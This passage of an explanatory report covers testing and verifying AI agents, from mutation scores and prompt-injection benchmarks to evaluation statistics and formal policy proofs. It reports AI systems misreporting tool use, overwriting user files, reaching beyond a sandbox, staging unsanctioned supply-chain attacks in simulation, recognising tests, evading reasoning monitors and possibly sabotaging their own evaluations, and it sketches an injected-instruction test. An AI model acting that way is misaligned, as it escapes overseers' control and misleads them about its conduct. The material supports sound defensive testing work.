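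Hasan and colleagues call on developers to adopt prompt regression testing. Developers would store a set of "golden" prompts, each with the meaning its response should have, and rerun them whenever the model changes. Unlike a snapshot test, this runs the real model, so it could detect a silent model update, but it costs more. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 judgements when a top reasoning model does the scoring, and suggest using smaller models as judges, checking a random subset, or running the tests overnight.

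### Controls that cover only some routes

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at whole projects instead of single tests. They chose 157 open-source agents that had at least 100 stars on GitHub in May 2026, and examined each one's documentation, code, settings and tests. They counted the projects that had each kind of test:

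| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests of ordinary code | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) | 8 (5.1%) |

Many of the security tests resemble the tests of permission rules described earlier. For example, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to check that it blocks forbidden websites and that a misleading web address can't get around the block.

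Even the eight projects in the last row may not test how a model responds to an attack. One of them, oh-my-claudecode, tests that each subagent's prompt begins with a fixed header and that the harness rejects file paths containing line breaks. These are useful checks on ordinary code, but they don't show whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in a file.

The reviewers found a path from untrusted text to a sensitive action in 45 projects, and 44 of these (97.8%) had no prompt-injection test. The true number of projects with such a path is probably much higher, because 119 of the 157 agents could use a browser and any web page can contain injected instructions.

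The most important finding for permission rules is that a control on one route to a capability may be missing on another. In 152 projects, the agent had several overlapping routes. Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a shell, file tools, a browser and MCP servers. Another project, HexStrike AI, had an API that gave access to the computer's shell without requiring a login.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it puts the $200 limit in the code behind its chat window, and later adds a nightly job in which the agent answers emailed complaints. If the job calls the payment code directly, the agent can refund $240 without approval, and every test of the chat window still passes.

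Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects rather than to one way of reaching it. The shop would put the limit in the code that makes payments, which is a step towards complete mediation. They also recommend writing, for each powerful route, a test that fails when somebody removes the control.

The counts cover only the tests and protections visible in projects' repositories, and they don't measure whether these work. Some projects may have others that they don't publish. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands, 137 had some form of approval and 103 some form of sandbox, but these controls may not cover every route. Likewise, the 60.5% includes projects with very few safety tests. The reviewers settled unclear cases by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed.

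### Lines run and faults caught

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests of ten popular open-source agents to measure how thorough those tests were. They focused on the part of the harness that depends on the model's output. A line of code belongs to this part if it uses a value that came from the model, directly or through other code, or if such a value determines whether the line runs.

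In the shop's agent, model-dependent code includes the code that reads a refund request, checks it against the permission list and pays the money, but not the code that loads settings at startup. In the ten agents, model-dependent code made up 22% of lines on average but contained 32% of the branches, the alternative paths at each decision.

The researchers used two main measures:

- **Line coverage** is the share of lines that the tests run at least once.
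- **Mutation score** is the share of planted faults that the tests catch. A program makes one small change to the code, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and reruns the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the fault.

Tests can reach full coverage and still miss serious faults. Suppose the shop's harness refuses any refund above $200 without approval. One test confirms that a $240 refund without approval is refused, and another confirms that a $50 refund is paid. Together they run every line of the check, so its coverage is 100%. If somebody changes the limit to $230, both tests still pass. Planting this fault would show the developers that they need a test just above $200.

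The ten agents differed enormously:

| Agent | Line coverage of model-dependent code | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 3.6% |
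| **Average** | **44.3%** | **33.6%** |

In eight of the ten projects, the tests covered a smaller share of the model-dependent code than of the project as a whole. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that tests did run, but no test failed. Earlier research summarised in *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) similarly found that coverage was only weakly related to the ability to find faults, and that the share of code that tests ran was up to 51 percentage points higher than the share they checked.

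#### Policy guards

Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in the model-dependent code and checked whether the tests covered every outcome. The tests did so for 26% of the points and never ran another 50% at all. Thirty of the points were policy guards, which check whether a rule permits an action. Tests fully covered 15 of these, the highest share for any type of decision, but with so few guards sampled, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

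Tests can fully cover a guard without ever running the real permission list. The researchers suggest that guards are easy to cover because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" once and "deny" once. Such a test shows that the harness stops when it receives "deny", but not that the real list would return "deny" for a shell command.

Tests often replace real components with stand-ins, and coding agents do this even more than people do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of test changes by coding agents added stand-ins, compared with 26% of those by others. According to the paper, a passing test that uses a stand-in doesn't guarantee that the code works unless the stand-in matches the real component.

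#### Why Kimi Code did better than OpenClaw

Both Kimi Code (Moonshot AI's coding agent) and OpenClaw use many stand-ins, so the difference in their scores must have another cause. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to how easily developers can set up a realistic situation. A model's output often passes through several components before it reaches the code under test, and each component needs particular data in a particular order.

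Kimi Code has reusable helpers that produce complete model responses, scripted sequences of tool calls, and local servers that imitate outside services, so a developer can take a working conversation and change one detail. OpenClaw's test setups are less systematic, and developers often have to rebuild the whole situation. Kohl and colleagues also argue that scripted models and recorded traces increase coverage, but their evaluation was qualitative.

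An experiment with a tool called HarnessTester supports the idea that the helpers made the difference, though the comparison between the two agents can't prove it. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to find model-dependent code that no test reaches and have a language model write tests for it. The model has instructions to keep the test situation realistic and can look up how the agent's components fit together. In two hours per project, the tool raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. Without the support for realistic situations, the gain was about half as large.

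#### The bugs that HarnessTester found

The researchers then ran HarnessTester on recent versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. It found 122 real bugs, 88 of them new, for about $82 in total. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time the paper was submitted. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose archived repository no longer accepted reports.

One of the new bugs could expose passwords. Browser Use can save a history of the agent's actions, and it is supposed to replace secrets with placeholders first. The code did this for ordinary text and simple lists but skipped any list inside another list, so a key in an inner list was saved unchanged. The developers fixed the bug after HarnessTester's test revealed it.

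The paper does not report how many of the 122 bugs affect safety. In a trial on 250 past bugs that the agents' own tests had missed, HarnessTester detected only 43 (17%), even though it was given the location of each bug. The trial also tested two general test-writing tools in each programming language, and the better ones together detected only two of the bugs.

### Bugs between the model and the harness

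Some bugs appear only when the model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 255 of them from the public bug reports of Codex, Gemini CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. The researchers started with 32,373 reports, filtered out those that were irrelevant or had little discussion, and read the remaining 3,037.

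In one such bug, from Gemini CLI, the model wrote a commit message (a short description of a code change) that contained backticks. The harness passed the message to the shell in a git commit command. A shell runs text between backticks as a command, so it treated part of the message as a second command. A rule that allowed only git commit could have let that second command through.

The bugs had five kinds of symptom:

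- **Silent error (108 bugs).** The agent seems to work normally, but the result is wrong.
- **Crash (71).** The session ends or becomes unusable.
- **Visible error (34).** The user sees an error message in place of a normal answer.
- **Retry loop (33).** The agent repeats the same failing action.
- **Hang (9).** The agent stops making progress.

Silent errors are the hardest to test for, because a test needs an oracle that can detect them. In one report, Codex claimed to have opened a browser's developer tools and checked the network traffic, but it had no access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls. A test that checked only the final answer would have passed. A better oracle compares the agent's claims with the log of its tool calls. Silent errors are probably more common than the count suggests, since users can report only the ones they notice.

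The same model output can also have different effects in different harnesses. When a model supplied an unexpected argument to a tool, LangChain usually crashed, while Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model, which then tried again and sometimes got stuck in a loop. A test that passes with one harness is therefore little evidence of how the agent will behave with another.

Chen and colleagues recommend storing the model output that triggered a bug and replaying it in a test to keep the repaired bug from returning. For the Gemini CLI bug, a scripted model would request a commit with a harmless command between backticks, and the test would check that the command did not run.

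Developers and users often disagree about where a bug should be fixed. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Of the 255 bugs, developers merged a harness change for 62 and attributed 39 to the model. For the other 154, they gave no clear answer or did not respond.

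### When a developer reports that all tests pass

A mutation score gives a rough idea of how much a passing set of tests should reassure us. Suppose one in ten changes to the shop's harness introduces a fault in the model-dependent code, and the tests catch such faults as often as they catch planted ones. With the average score of 33.6%, the probability that a change has a fault even though all tests pass is:

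0.10 × 0.664 / (0.10 × 0.664 + 0.90) ≈ 6.9%

The tests have reduced the risk from 10% to about 7%. With Kimi Code's score, the risk would fall to about 3%, and with RD-Agent's it would hardly change. Planted faults are simpler than many real ones, so the actual benefit may be smaller. The calculation covers only faults in the harness, so it doesn't account for whether the model follows its prompt.

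The shop can learn more about a particular safety rule from a short experiment than from its total number of tests. It can delete the refund limit from its payment code and rerun all the tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks the limit. The shop can then restore the limit and request an excessive refund through every route, including the nightly job.

These studies can't show how thoroughly companies test closed-source agents. Chen and colleagues left out Claude Code because its harness and changes aren't public, and Dai and colleagues warn that closed-source and enterprise agents may differ from their sample. A company may have large private test suites, apply further controls on its own servers, and check prompt changes as broadly as Anthropic promised to after its April postmortem.

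A large company's backing doesn't guarantee that an agent is thoroughly tested. RD-Agent, a Microsoft project, had the lowest mutation score of the ten. Customers who can't read a product's tests can still ask the vendor what mutation score its permission code has and whether its tests cover every route to payments, files and commands.

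## What can behavioural evaluation show, and with what confidence?

The shop could pass every test described so far without running the real model. Behavioural evaluation runs the model many times, on tasks with a known right outcome, and counts how often the agent goes wrong. Of the five checks, only this one can measure how often the agent asks for a manager's approval before refunding $240. The result is a rate with a margin of error, and it applies to conversations like those in the test.

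### From task to score

Suppose the shop wants to test its refund rule on the customer with the broken coffee machine. One run goes as follows:

1. **Setup.** The evaluation software starts a private copy of the order system, containing a $240 order and no approval. The payment and email tools act only on this copy, so no real money moves. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents that handle bank cards, gives every phone call a fresh copy of the service and its database, so that one run can't affect the next.
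2. **Customer.** A second language model plays the customer. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, writes this model's instructions from a profile, a goal and background knowledge. Here they might describe an impatient regular who wants $240 back today and will claim that a manager agreed by phone.
3. **Conversation.** The agent runs with its real model, prompt and harness. The simulated customer sees only the agent's replies. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, it has no tools and can't see the database or the checks that will decide the score.
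4. **End.** The run stops when the agent signals that it has finished. *One Success Isn't Reliability* also stops it after ten follow-up messages from the customer.
5. **Score.** Ordinary code reads the database and the log of tool calls. The run fails if the refunds on the order exceed $200 and the log contains no approval.

An agent that never refunds anything would get full marks under that rule alone, so the shop also needs to check that the agent asked a manager. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-records software, gives each check a score of 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a single 0 fails the run. A forbidden step therefore fails the run even if the database ends up correct, and a persuasive reply can't make up for a missing transaction. The final score doesn't reflect anything that nobody wrote a check for.

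The private copy has to be properly isolated. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

### Database checks and model judges

Code that reads the database returns the same result for the same record every time, but that result can be wrong. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench, the forerunner of the airline benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's replies contain certain text. If the required text were "$240", a reply with "240 dollars" would fail. Such errors are easy to reproduce, so a developer who finds one can fix it permanently.

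The database doesn't record what the agent told the customer. The agent may have promised a refund it never issued, or given out somebody else's address. *VAmoS Bench* catches some of these cases by comparing the log of tool calls with what the agent said on the phone. For the rest, developers often use a model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and answers questions about it.

When a fault is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases it finds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a leaked address. A judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 flags about 59 conversations, and only 15% of those flags are correct. A developer who reported the raw count would give a leak rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. People who read the 59 flagged conversations can remove the false alarms, but they won't see the leak that the judge missed.

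AISI dealt with both kinds of error in a monitor that looks for models cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and ran it on cheating attempts that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. Since the monitor may still miss some attempts, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* shows its judge only the user's instruction and the agent's visible replies. The judge rules only on what the replies contain and can't overturn the programmed checks. The same arrangement would suit the shop, with code checking whether money moved and a judge deciding whether the agent promised it.

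### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the agent breaks the refund rule with some unknown probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of how often the agent fails, because the true rate could be zero and the test can't rule that out.

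| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The test conversations all involve refund requests above $200, but most real conversations don't, so the failure rate in the tests should be applied only to those that do. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and one in twenty involves such a request, a 1% failure rate means about five unapproved refunds a day, or $1,200 at $240 each. Applying the 1% rate to all 10,000 conversations would overstate this as 100 refunds, or $24,000, a day.

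The bound gets worse quickly when something does go wrong. One failure in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6%.

Comparing two versions takes many more runs than testing one. Suppose the old prompt fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%. In 300 runs of each, the shop would expect three failures and six, a gap that chance often produces by itself. To have an 80% probability of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the shop needs this many runs per version:

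n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk (in a two-sided test) and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce the number of tasks needed. In the best case, where the new version fails on every task the old one failed and on an equal number of others, about 800 tasks are enough. A team that runs 50 test conversations before each release can detect a disaster, but it has almost no chance of noticing that a rare failure has become twice as common.

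### Repeats and new tasks

These formulas assume independent runs, an assumption developers can easily violate by repeating a few tasks. Suppose the shop reaches 300 runs by running ten conversations 30 times each, and the agent breaks the rule only when a customer claims a manager has already agreed, in which case it always pays. If 10% of real requests include that claim, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of ten randomly chosen tasks will include it. All 300 runs would then be clean, although the agent fails on one request in ten. Three hundred different randomly chosen tasks would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

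In the extreme case where every repeat of a task gives the same result, the ten tasks provide only ten observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%. Real agents vary from run to run, so 30 repeats add some information, but much less than 30 new tasks would.

Repeats are useful instead for finding out how dependably the agent handles one particular task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will usually pass a single run, but it will pass eight in a row only 43% of the time. For a complaint that arrives every day, the 43% figure is closer to what the shop cares about.

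Even 300 different tasks only sample the situations that somebody thought of, and a model plays the customers. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people when testing agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with real people on τ-bench and measures how far their behaviour diverges. More runs narrow the margin of error for simulated customers, but they can't correct for differences in how real customers write. The shop could have its staff play some customers, or base the tasks on real complaints.

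The ranking of two models can reverse in another scenario. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's evaluation of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. When asked to complete a cybersecurity exercise, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In these attacks, an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

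Both results can be true of the same model. OpenAI built its evaluation after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test, and a good result shows that the model handles similar situations well. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

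### Averages that hide regressions

A new version can improve overall while getting worse at something important. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test conversations, and successes rise from 900 to 920. In 50 of those conversations, the customer claims that a manager has already approved, and successes fall from 48 to 35. If the team looked only at the overall average, it would release the new version. The team could also overreact to a single failure in a conversation that passed last week, when the model's responses simply vary from run to run.

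Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose to look between these two levels, at *slices*. A slice is a group of similar test cases on which the old version mostly succeeds or mostly fails. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the old version on every test case and keep the logs.
2. Compute ten measurements from each log. For a coding agent, these include the share of its steps spent on testing and how much of its editing was in one file.
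3. Use a search program to sort the cases into slices with similar measurements and consistent results.
4. After a change, run between one and four cases from each slice on the new version.
5. Rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse, so that the team can spend the rest of its testing budget at the top of the list.

Muse and colleagues tried this on mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, with 500 real software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. They examined two changes of model and two edits that the agent's developers had made to its prompt:

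| Change | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Prompt edit: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt edit: commands sent as tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

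In three of the four changes, the overall score rose while between 7 and 13 slices got worse. The fourth change looks harmless in review. It renamed the command for submitting work, told the agent to submit only after finishing everything, and ruled out further work afterwards. The agent then solved 29 fewer issues, although some of that difference could be due to chance.

The number of worse slices probably overstates the real damage. Muse and colleagues count any rise in failures, and many slices contain only five or six issues, so one unlucky run can make a slice count as worse. They also build some slices from issues that the old version solved, and these slices can only stay the same or get worse. Because some of those successes were lucky, rerunning the old version unchanged would also make some slices look worse.

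CASPER seems to direct testing to the right places. Its ranking found the slices that had got worse sooner than a random order did, for all four changes and at every testing budget. Its slices were also more uniform. On average, 97% to 98% of the issues in a slice had the same result under the old version, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. This is partly because CASPER's search program aimed for uniform results and the clustering methods did not.

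The shop can start without a search program by labelling its test conversations by hand, for example as requests above $200, repeated refunds on one order, claims of earlier approval, and conversations in Spanish. It then compares versions within each labelled group, or slice. Small slices give weak evidence, though. Twenty runs without a failure in one slice are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%. With 50 slices and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. A slice that looks worse is a good reason to run a few hundred more conversations of that kind.

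Splitting test results into slices helps only if the test set contains the affected cases. Anthropic's first evaluations of Claude Code's length limit missed the drop in quality for a similar reason.

### Attackers choose their inputs

So far, the customers have been ordinary people who arrive more or less at random, but an attacker looks for a message that makes the agent break a rule. Average-case testing estimates how often the agent fails in normal use, while adversarial testing searches for inputs that make it fail. An agent may break the refund rule in one in 1,000 ordinary conversations, but every time for an attacker who knows what to write.

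A common test for prompt injection comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as handling a bank payment, and one of its tools returns data in which the tester has hidden an attacker's instruction. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both results matter, because an agent that ignored everything its tools returned would resist every injection but be useless.

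In the shop's version, an order record would contain a note telling the agent to email another customer's address to an outsider. The run would fail if the simulated outbox contained such an email.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* treats prompt injection separately from jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its rules. It reports jailbreak tests with fixed prompts and over several turns of conversation. Resistance to jailbreaks can fall from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted what the two GPT-6.2 models refuse after seeing their resistance regress.

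SecureBio, an outside tester, found another regression in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a set of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused them, unlike earlier models in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

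All the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A test of the finished product alone would have passed without revealing that one of its two layers of protection had almost disappeared. The shop faces the same choice once it adds a refund limit to its payment code. With the limit in place, no test conversation can end in an excessive refund, however badly the model behaves. To find out what the model does, the shop has to count the requests that the limit blocked or run the evaluation without the limit.

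Passing tests against known attacks puts no upper limit on how often new attacks will succeed. The 3/n rule works only if the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will meet. Known attacks are not a random sample, because developers have had time to train models and write filters against them, and attackers have good reason to try something else. Attackers can also keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%, and the attacker can then reuse whatever worked.

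"The agent resisted all 500 injections in our collection" is still a useful regression result. It shows that those 500 attacks did not succeed in the latest runs, and developers can easily rerun them after every change. It does not establish a failure rate below 0.6%, because the 3/n rule doesn't hold for a collection of known attacks. A limit in the harness is a better defence against unknown attacks.

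### Models that recognise tests

A model may detect that it is being tested from clues such as an order database with only four orders or a customer called Test User. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more tests of the same sort won't correct the error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports, in highlights that Mowshowitz quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects later versions to be evaluation-aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course.

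Other measurements point the same way:

- Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.
- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave much lower figures for earlier models: 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental ones.
- According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

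The percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a precise trend.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Hobbhahn reports that, in experiments, removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Those experiments are the best reason to think some safety scores are too favourable. Apollo Research (2026) adds that the problem becomes harder to detect as models improve, because a more capable model is probably better at hiding its awareness.

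Most measurements of evaluation awareness rely on the model's written reasoning, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as if it recognised a test, with no trace of this in its reasoning.

Suppose the shop's agent shows awareness of being tested in 41% of 300 clean runs. Discarding those runs leaves 177 and raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 1% to 1.7%. But if the agent also recognised some of the remaining tests without showing it, the new bound is too low by an unknown amount.

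The effect of a model recognising a test probably depends on the kind of failure. If a model overlooks the first of two $190 refunds by mistake, knowing about the test would help it only by making it more careful. Recognising the test would help more if the model were deliberately hiding something. For an ordinary support agent, mistakes and prompt injections are probably a larger risk than deliberate concealment.

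#### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder for models to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on its own staff's Codex traffic, which contains real work rather than invented scenarios.

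The shop could do something similar with old complaints by replacing the customers' personal details, loading a realistic number of orders into the test database, and letting the agent continue each conversation from the customer's first message. This would also reduce the problem of simulated customers whose messages don't sound like a real person's. It can't remove every clue that the conversation is a test, since a model with web access might look up a parcel number and find that no such parcel exists.

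Developers should also be careful about who builds the tests. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help with the software that evaluated those same models. A misaligned model could sabotage such software. If the shop's developers have a coding agent write the evaluation, a person should at least confirm that the evaluation fails when the shop's agent pays an unapproved refund.

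#### Monitoring after release

The other response is to monitor the agent during real work, when there is no test for it to recognise. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to search for misbehaviour.

The shop can do much of this with an ordinary database query that lists every refund above $200 without an approval. At 10,000 conversations a day, it collects 300 conversations with real customers every 43 minutes, as many as the evaluation ran. But by the time the query finds a bad refund, the shop has already paid it. The shop can limit the damage by giving a new version only 1% of conversations at first, or 100 a day, and increasing the share as long as the query finds nothing.

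AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. One of the techniques at risk is reading a model's reasoning, and IAPS recommends that developers keep that reasoning readable.

Monitoring actions may remain effective for longer. According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card shows that monitors given only actions worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to interpret. The shop's query covers only actions, namely payments and approvals. It would miss an address the agent gave away in a reply, so the shop would still need a judge or a person to read a sample of real conversations.

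## What can formal verification prove about an agent?

Three hundred test conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and they give no firm limit on what an attacker could achieve. A proof has no such margin of error because it covers every case, but it applies to only part of the agent. In current work, that part is the policy (the rules that decide which tool calls may run) and sometimes the code that applies it. The model appears in the proof only as a source of requests, any of which might arrive at any time.

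*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit for agents that run shell commands. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole policy and can make the model issue any command. A theorem that holds against this attacker therefore holds for any model, including one that the provider updates without notice.

### Why the proofs leave out the model

The shop would like to prove that the model itself never requests a refund above $200 without approval, whatever a customer writes. This property is easy to state precisely because it concerns only tool calls, but it is harder to prove.

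The main obstacle to proving things about a large model is that its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which have little structure that a proof can use. The number of possible messages matters less. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^5,000 messages of 1,000 tokens, but mathematicians often prove things about infinitely many cases by using structure, such as the fact that a rule looks only at the amount. Researchers have verified properties of neural networks, but mostly narrow properties of much smaller ones, for example that slight changes to a picture never change its label.

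The theorem is probably also false for most models. Attackers keep finding messages that make models break their rules, and a single such message disproves a claim about all messages. A weaker theorem could put an upper limit on how often the model breaks the rule, but it would need a reliable mathematical description of what customers write, which nobody has.

The shortage of people who can write proofs is becoming less of a problem. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write proofs about their policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects mistakes. But none of the 2026 systems described below is designed to prove how the agent's own model will behave.

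### Comparing policies by what they permit

Developers can already use proofs to review changes to a policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes policies in Cedar, AWS's policy language, as sets of rules that permit or forbid an action, optionally under conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. With amounts in whole dollars, the shop's rule for refunds without approval might be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
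when { context.amount <= 200 };
```

If a developer changes 200 to 500, the shop can compare the two versions with a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

1. A compiler translates each version into a formula about an unknown request. The old policy allows the refund if amount ≤ 200, and the new one if amount ≤ 500.
2. The shop asks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. The formula is amount ≤ 500 and amount > 200.
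3. The solver returns an example, such as a refund of $350. This is a counterexample to the claim that the edit permits nothing new.
4. The shop asks the reverse question: is there a request that the old policy allows and the new one refuses? The amount would have to be at most 200 and above 500. The solver reports that no such number exists, so the edit takes nothing away.

If neither question has an answer, the policies are equivalent. A textual comparison would flag a change from "amount <= 200" to "!(amount > 200)", even though the change affects no decision. For the change to 500, it would show the edited number, but the reader would have to work out the effect. That is easy with one rule but hard with forty, because in Cedar a forbid rule overrides any permit rule, even one in another file.

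The shop could test every possible request against a rule this simple, but not against one that also checked order dates and email addresses. The solver can cover every request even for the more complex rule.

In 2025, AWS released a compiler that produces such formulas, along with a command-line tool that compares sets of policies. AWS also proved that the compiler's formulas match Cedar's decisions. Rust Digger's *Symbolic Cedar Compiler (SymCC)* lists other checks, such as whether a policy refuses everything. Each check can return a counterexample.

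A semantic comparison makes a good regression test because it fails when an edit permits something new, and the failure message gives a concrete request that a reviewer can judge. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Progent uses a solver to determine whether each policy update narrows or expands what an agent may do.

Like a snapshot test, the comparison can't find a limit that was wrong from the start. To find one, the shop has to write the requirement separately and search for an allowed request that violates it. ActGov does this before deployment, using a solver to search for cases in which the policy violates a stated safety requirement. Each case it finds leads to a revision.

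### Limits that span several calls

Two refunds of $150 on one order both pass a limit of $200 per call, but together they come to $300. A limit on the total has to take the first refund into account, and such rules about earlier events are common. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, examined the instruction files of open-source agent projects and found rules about the order of actions, such as running tests before committing code, in 90% of the projects. Cedar doesn't remember earlier requests, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, point out. The harness can keep the necessary facts itself and supply them with each request. Some newer languages build this memory in:

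- Dogwood, which *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites, adds conditions about past events to policies derived from Cedar.
- *Agentproof* (2026) turns rules about the order of events into small state machines, which need only a table lookup for each new event.

For a limit on the total, the harness can keep a running sum s for each order, starting at zero. It allows a refund of x only if s + x ≤ 200, and then adds x to s. A short proof shows that s never exceeds 200:

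- At the start, s is 0.
- If the harness refuses a request, s stays the same.
- If the harness allows a request, the new value is s + x, which the check has just found to be at most 200.

This is a proof by induction, so it holds for any number of requests. But the theorem only limits s, which can differ from the amount paid out. Suppose the check allows negative amounts, and the model requests refunds of $150, −$150 and $150. The second request passes the check and returns s to zero, although the payment service rejects it. The third request then passes too, and the customer ends up with $300 even though s never exceeded 200.

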